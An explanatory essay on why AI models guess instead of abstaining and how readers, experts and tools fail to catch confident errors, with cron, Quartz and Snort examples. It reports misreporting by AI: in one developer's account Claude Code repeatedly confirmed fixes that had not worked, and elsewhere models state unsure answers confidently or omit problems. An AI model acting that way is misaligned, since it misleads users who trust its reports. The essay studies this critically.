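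A ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should answer. OpenAI's ranking is compatible with a penalty of 0.1 points for a wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile above 9% confidence, and with a penalty of 9 points, which makes it worthwhile only above 90%. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, call the ranking vague. The right penalty depends on the job, since running a report on the wrong day does much less harm than deleting data on the wrong day.

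In 2026, Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 5 found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. This is more worrying than plain ignorance, because some sign of the doubt existed but didn't reach the user.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions when it had no access to sources. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, the extra answers were right a little less than half the time. A benchmark that counted only right answers would have shown an improvement.

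Some tests do penalize errors. The main score in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), for example, ranks a wrong answer below an abstention. Live in the Future gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a "hallucination rate" of 86% on this test, and concludes that the model produced about 1.5 false answers for each correct one. But the two figures add up to 143%, so they can't both be shares of all the questions. The 86% is more likely the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly. In that case, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 37% of all questions and abstained on about 6%, which makes 0.65 wrong answers for each correct one.

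On the same reading, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 36% of the questions it did not answer correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 50%. The tendency to guess varies widely between leading models. All of these models have successors as of December 2026, and a company can change how often a model abstains from one version to the next, as Mythos 5.1 shows.

An agent could also hide uncertainty by not mentioning problems it ran into. Suppose it can't find the documentation for the installed scheduler and writes the cron line from memory. If it doesn't report this, the user has good reason to think the agent checked the line.

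### Guesses or hallucinations

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* that "hallucination" is the wrong word for a model's false answers. A pupil who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin could write "Thomas Edison", and guesses like this would occasionally score a point. Most pupils don't guess, because a silly answer is embarrassing. A model is trained to predict text and isn't held back by embarrassment, so it gives its best guess even when the chance of being right is tiny.

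Alexander thinks the word matters because "hallucination" makes models seem broken in some alien way, and people who regard them as blind pattern-matchers then take the errors as proof. "Guess" suggests a capable system whose training rewarded the wrong thing, which Alexander sees as a failure of alignment. *Worth Reading* (2026), a post on the networking blog ipSpace.net, focuses more on blame, arguing that nobody is quite responsible for a hallucination, whereas everyone knows who is responsible for a shameless guess.

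Alexander's evidence that models have some awareness of guessing is research in which a model that was making things up showed internal activity associated with deception. Readers of Astral Codex Ten reasonably objected that human brain activity also differs between true and false memories, even when the person sincerely reports both as true, so a difference inside the model doesn't show that it knows it is guessing. Several readers preferred "confabulation", psychology's term for filling a gap in memory with an invention that the speaker believes.

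During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is higher the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Pretraining therefore penalizes misplaced confidence. The scoring that doesn't penalize wrong guesses occurs in later training and in benchmarks, as Kalai and colleagues also argue.

Guessing and confabulating suggest different remedies for someone checking a cron line. The birthday answers look like guesses. The three dates disagreed, so asking again exposed the problem, and a better-trained model could have abstained. A model that writes `1-5` for Quartz every time is closer to confabulating. There may be no internal sign of uncertainty, so repeating the question or asking for the model's confidence would produce the same answer with the same assurance. Only the Quartz manual or the scheduler's own list of run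 times would show the error.

Asking the same question several times in fresh conversations is a rough way to tell the two kinds of error apart. Dan W tried the original Rovo prompt only once, so there is no way to know which kind the `1-5` was.

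## Whether readers notice the error

If neither the tool nor the wording of an answer shows a mistake, the remaining safeguard is a person who reads the answer before using it. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave readers a good chance to catch mistakes by showing security experts Snort rules that a model had written and asking them directly whether each rule was correct.

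Snort is a program that watches network traffic and raises an alert when something matches one of its rules. Like a cron line, a rule can be valid and still do the wrong thing. Here is a constructed example:

`alert tcp any any -> $HOME_NET 22 (msg:"SSH login attempt"; content:"SSH-"; sid:1000001;)`

The rule matches connections to port 22, the usual port for remote logins over SSH. If the server on this network uses port 2222 instead, Snort loads the rule without an error but never raises the alert. The administrator sees an empty log, just as they would if nobody had tried to log in.

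### Ten experts and forty verdicts

Di Filippo and colleagues asked 27 open models for rules to protect networks with known weaknesses. Snort's compiler accepted 1,863 of the 2,871 outputs that looked like Snort rules, or 65%. In one of the six network scenarios, 55% of the valid rules had failed at first and passed only after the model received the error message.

For the human part of the study, the researchers used rules from the best-ranked model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, and removed those with obviously invented details, such as addresses that didn't exist in the network. They invited 137 people, and ten completed the survey. Four had at least three years of experience, and most of the others had about one.

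Each expert saw a rule beside a map of the network and a list of its weaknesses. They judged the rule correct enough to adopt 37.5% of the time. When asked whether they would deploy a rule exactly as written, they answered no in over 70% of cases.

One expert noticed that a rule applied to port 22 although the software uses port 2222. Another found a rule with a message about an SSH attack but a condition that matched SMB, a file-sharing protocol. Several complained that the rules were too general and would raise alerts on normal traffic.

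The four most experienced experts accepted 5 of the 16 rules they judged (31%). If all ten experts judged one rule in each of four scenarios, they accepted 15 of 40 in total, so the other six accepted 10 of 24 (42%). Two or three different verdicts would have closed that gap, so it is weak evidence for Di Filippo and colleagues' claim that expertise is a critical factor.

The study also can't show whether the experts were right, because the researchers compiled the rules but report no test against attack traffic. In the last scenario, one expert thought the rule "should work fine" and another wrote, "I don't think the tracking will work." One participant asked for a tool to test rules against recordings of real attacks.

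Even a correct objection can include a mistake. One of the most experienced participants objected to a rule about an old version of SMB because it watched UDP port 445, which the participant said belongs to an encrypted variant, SMB over QUIC. The objection is correct because the old version uses TCP, not UDP, but the participant was wrong about the port, since SMB over QUIC normally uses 443.

These experts were looking for faults because the survey asked them to, whereas someone who asks a model for a rule in the middle of other work isn't told to look for any.

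### Answers that explain themselves well

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and found errors in 52% of the answers. Current models do much better, so that figure is out of date, but the study also tested how well people notice errors.

Twelve participants, nearly all students, compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones for up to eight questions. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight. The participants had 20 minutes and could search the web and run the code, and all tried code from at least one answer. They still missed 39% of the wrong answers.

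Seven of the twelve said that logical explanations and complete, readable solutions had convinced them, and two said they trusted the answers because the writing sounded human. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching errors in answers about it, though with twelve people they could have missed a modest one.

A syntax checker would have helped very little, because only 2% of the code errors in the 517 answers were syntax errors. Another 48% were faulty logic, and 39% were wrong or invented library calls.

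Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them. The paper later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). In the two main experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated how likely each was to be correct.

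The researchers scored the estimates by pairing right answers with wrong ones and counting how often the right answer received the higher estimate. People who read the models' ordinary explanations gave the right answer the higher estimate in 59% to 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own token probabilities ranked the right answer higher in 75% to 78% of pairs, so they contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

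Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the barest answers had about nine. Across the three models, people ranked the right answer above the wrong one in only 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% with the barest answers. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not clearly better at this.

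Readers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who received explanations or retrieved passages were, on average, more than 60% confident in their wrong judgments.

### One wrong digit in a good answer

Suppose the model that wrote `0 0 9 ? * 1-5` for a Quartz user's weekday job also explains the line. It explains the seconds field and the question mark correctly but wrongly says that `1-5` means Monday to Friday. Replacing `1-5` with `2-6` in both the line and the explanation would correct the answer without changing anything else, so readers can't tell from the explanation's style or length whether the digits are right.

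The correct details can make the error harder to see. A colleague who knows about the question mark has probably read the Quartz manual and seen how it numbers weekdays. A model may have learned the two facts from different pages, so a correct question mark is weaker evidence that the weekday number is also correct.

A model's past record can also mislead users, because they judge it mostly on common questions. Kabir and colleagues found errors in 45% of ChatGPT's answers to popular questions and 58% of its answers to unpopular ones. GPT-4o's gap between common and rare cloud API calls was far wider. A user who has received fifty correct crontab lines has good reason to trust the next one, but much less reason to trust the model's first Quartz line.

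Someone who knows that Quartz counts from Sunday would catch the error in `1-5`, but often has no need to ask. Some ask anyway, either to save typing or because they can recognize a correct line but couldn't write one from memory. Other readers won't catch the error by reading the answer more carefully, because the fact they're missing is in the manual.

A link to the manual would help readers more than further explanation. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation visibly contradicted itself, which the Quartz answer above does not do.

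### Three months of plausible fixes

A reader can also accept one wrong answer after another. In *The LLM Kept Saying “Fixed.” For Three Months, It Wasn’t*, Paterson describes this happening on a private server with about 66 scheduled scripts. This is a single developer's report, so it is not evidence of how common the problem is.

Paterson had written a monitor that sends an alert if it doesn't receive the signal each script should send when it runs. For three months, it sent two or three alerts a week saying that a script had never run. Paterson pasted each alert into a new session of Claude Code, which found a plausible cause, proposed a fix and confirmed that the fix had worked.

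Some of those fixes only postponed the alert by a few months, and others changed the wrong file. The underlying fault was that Paterson kept adding scripts to the monitor's list without adding the line of code that sends the signal. One script had collected 81 weather observations two minutes before the monitor flagged it as never having run.

If no alert arrives the day after a fix, the problem may be solved or the alert may only be postponed. The next alert came a week or two later and was for a different script, so it looked like a new fault. Claude had no memory of the earlier sessions, and Paterson, who remembered them, assumed after each confirmation that the problem was solved.

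When Paterson finally spent three hours on the whole system, another fault turned up. A script meant to install a new crontab safely installed it before checking it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 had both looked at the script without reporting the fault, and Paterson had never read the script. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was running ShellCheck, a program that looks for mistakes in shell scripts, and Paterson credits ShellCheck with the discovery.

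Parts of this account also sound right but need checking:

- ShellCheck mostly finds misuse of the shell language, such as missing quotation marks. It doesn't normally judge whether a script should check a crontab before installing it, so Sonnet may have noticed the fault itself.
- Paterson says that a malformed file would have wiped every job. But the `crontab` command would have refused to install a file with a syntax error. An empty or cut-off file would be more dangerous, because it can be valid.
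- The repaired script tests the file with `crontab -n`. That is a dry run on Debian, but cronie uses `-T` for this and `-n` for choosing a machine in a cluster.

### Experts and tools as a safeguard

Errors may do less harm if professionals check what they use or if tools report the errors. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026, and 89.8% said they regularly verify AI-generated code. The most common method was manual review, which 78.1% used, ahead of automated tests. The survey didn't measure how many errors the reviews caught.

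*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports a test in which 44 professional developers wrote security code with and without GitHub Copilot. None of them produced fully secure code in either case, even though they knew that the researchers would assess security. Many didn't realize that their code was insecure.

Tools help only if someone runs them and acts on the result. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, 2026) reports on automatic checks of about 302,600 sets of changes that five AI assistants made to public projects. Depending on the assistant, 7.5% to 14.8% of these sets introduced at least one problem the checks could detect. Many of these problems may be stylistic, but all of them entered the projects even though a tool could have reported them.

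How well the reply holds depends on the kind of mistake:

| Mistake | Does a tool report it? | Who could notice it by reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 24 in a crontab | Yes, on installation | Most people who use cron |
| An invented option in a tutorial | Yes, when someone runs the command | Someone who knows the program |
| `1-5` for weekdays in Quartz | No | Someone who knows Quartz, not only cron |
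| `0 9 1-7 * 1` for the first Monday | No | Someone who knows cron's rule for the two day fields |
| A Snort rule for port 22 on a server that uses 2222 | No | Someone who knows that server |

The reply is strongest for the first two mistakes, provided the tool runs before the error can do harm. For the others, it depends on finding the right expert. General experience with cron may even make `1-5` look more convincing, because it is correct in a crontab. Even expert knowledge of Snort would not reveal which port a particular server uses.

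Testing the output on a known case is a better way to catch all three silent mistakes than having an expert read it. A list of run times would show the errors in both schedules, and a trial login to the server would show that the Snort rule raises no alert.

### Telling readers that the model is unsure

A model could draw attention to a doubtful answer by saying it is unsure. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions, and everyone could consult other sources.

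For one group, half of the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". These people agreed with the AI less often than people who saw no hedges, and they got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

The hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was right, but they still helped, probably in part because half the answers were wrong, which made almost any extra doubt useful. If 95% of a model's answers were right, random hedges would mostly lead people to check correct answers.

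*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compares three ways of displaying uncertainty on a similar task. Each of the 192 participants saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, colored highlighting on words the model had given a low probability, or no uncertainty display.

| Display | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer, 1 to 5 |
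|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Highlighting words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made people check less. The share who clicked a link fell from 56% to 32%, and the share who searched the web fell from 34% to 25%. They seem to have used the scores instead of looking things up.

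(Checking didn't guarantee success either. One participant reported verifying everything carefully by web search and feeling very confident, but got half the questions right, no better than guessing.)

Highlighting words ought to suit cron best, because it could mark the one doubtful digit if the model's probability were split between `1-5` and `2-6`. But a model that would write `1-5` every time gives it a high probability, so the wrong digits would have no color, and the reader could take that as a sign that they were correct.

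Hedges work better when they match the model's real confidence. Steyvers and colleagues wrote versions of each answer that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal probability. In those ratings, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

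This still didn't lead people to more correct answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants had to choose their own answers, and most lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A cron user who reads "I am not sure" similarly lacks the knowledge to improve on the model's answer until they open the manual or list the run times.

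### A warning on every answer

None of these experiments tested a model that attached the same hedge to every answer. The closest evidence comes from Steyvers and colleagues' full set of ratings, before they matched the wording to the model's confidence. The hedges in that set appeared on both right and wrong answers and changed how much people believed them, but people ranked the right answer higher in only 54% to 57% of pairs, slightly less often than with ordinary explanations.

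When Kabir and colleagues did their study, ChatGPT's page had a one-line warning that it might produce inaccurate information. They judged the warning insufficient. Villavicencio and colleagues note that such warnings are everywhere and that people still accept wrong answers.

A hypothetical example shows the drawback of hedging on every line. Suppose a model writes 100 cron lines, ten of them wrong, and each takes two minutes to check. If the model hedges on all 100, a user who heeds every warning spends 200 minutes and finds all ten errors. If it hedges on only 20 lines, including eight of the wrong ones, the user spends 40 minutes and finds eight errors. Few people would keep checking all 100 lines when 90 of the warnings are false alarms, and a user who stops checking altogether finds none of the errors.

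A hedge can also be too vague to act on. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that even when a long answer marks its uncertain parts, users still have to decide which ones matter and what to do about them. A Quartz user who reads "This may contain errors" doesn't know what to check. A hedge such as "Check whether your scheduler counts Sunday as 0 or 1" would show them which digit to look up in the manual, but none of these experiments tested a hedge that specific.
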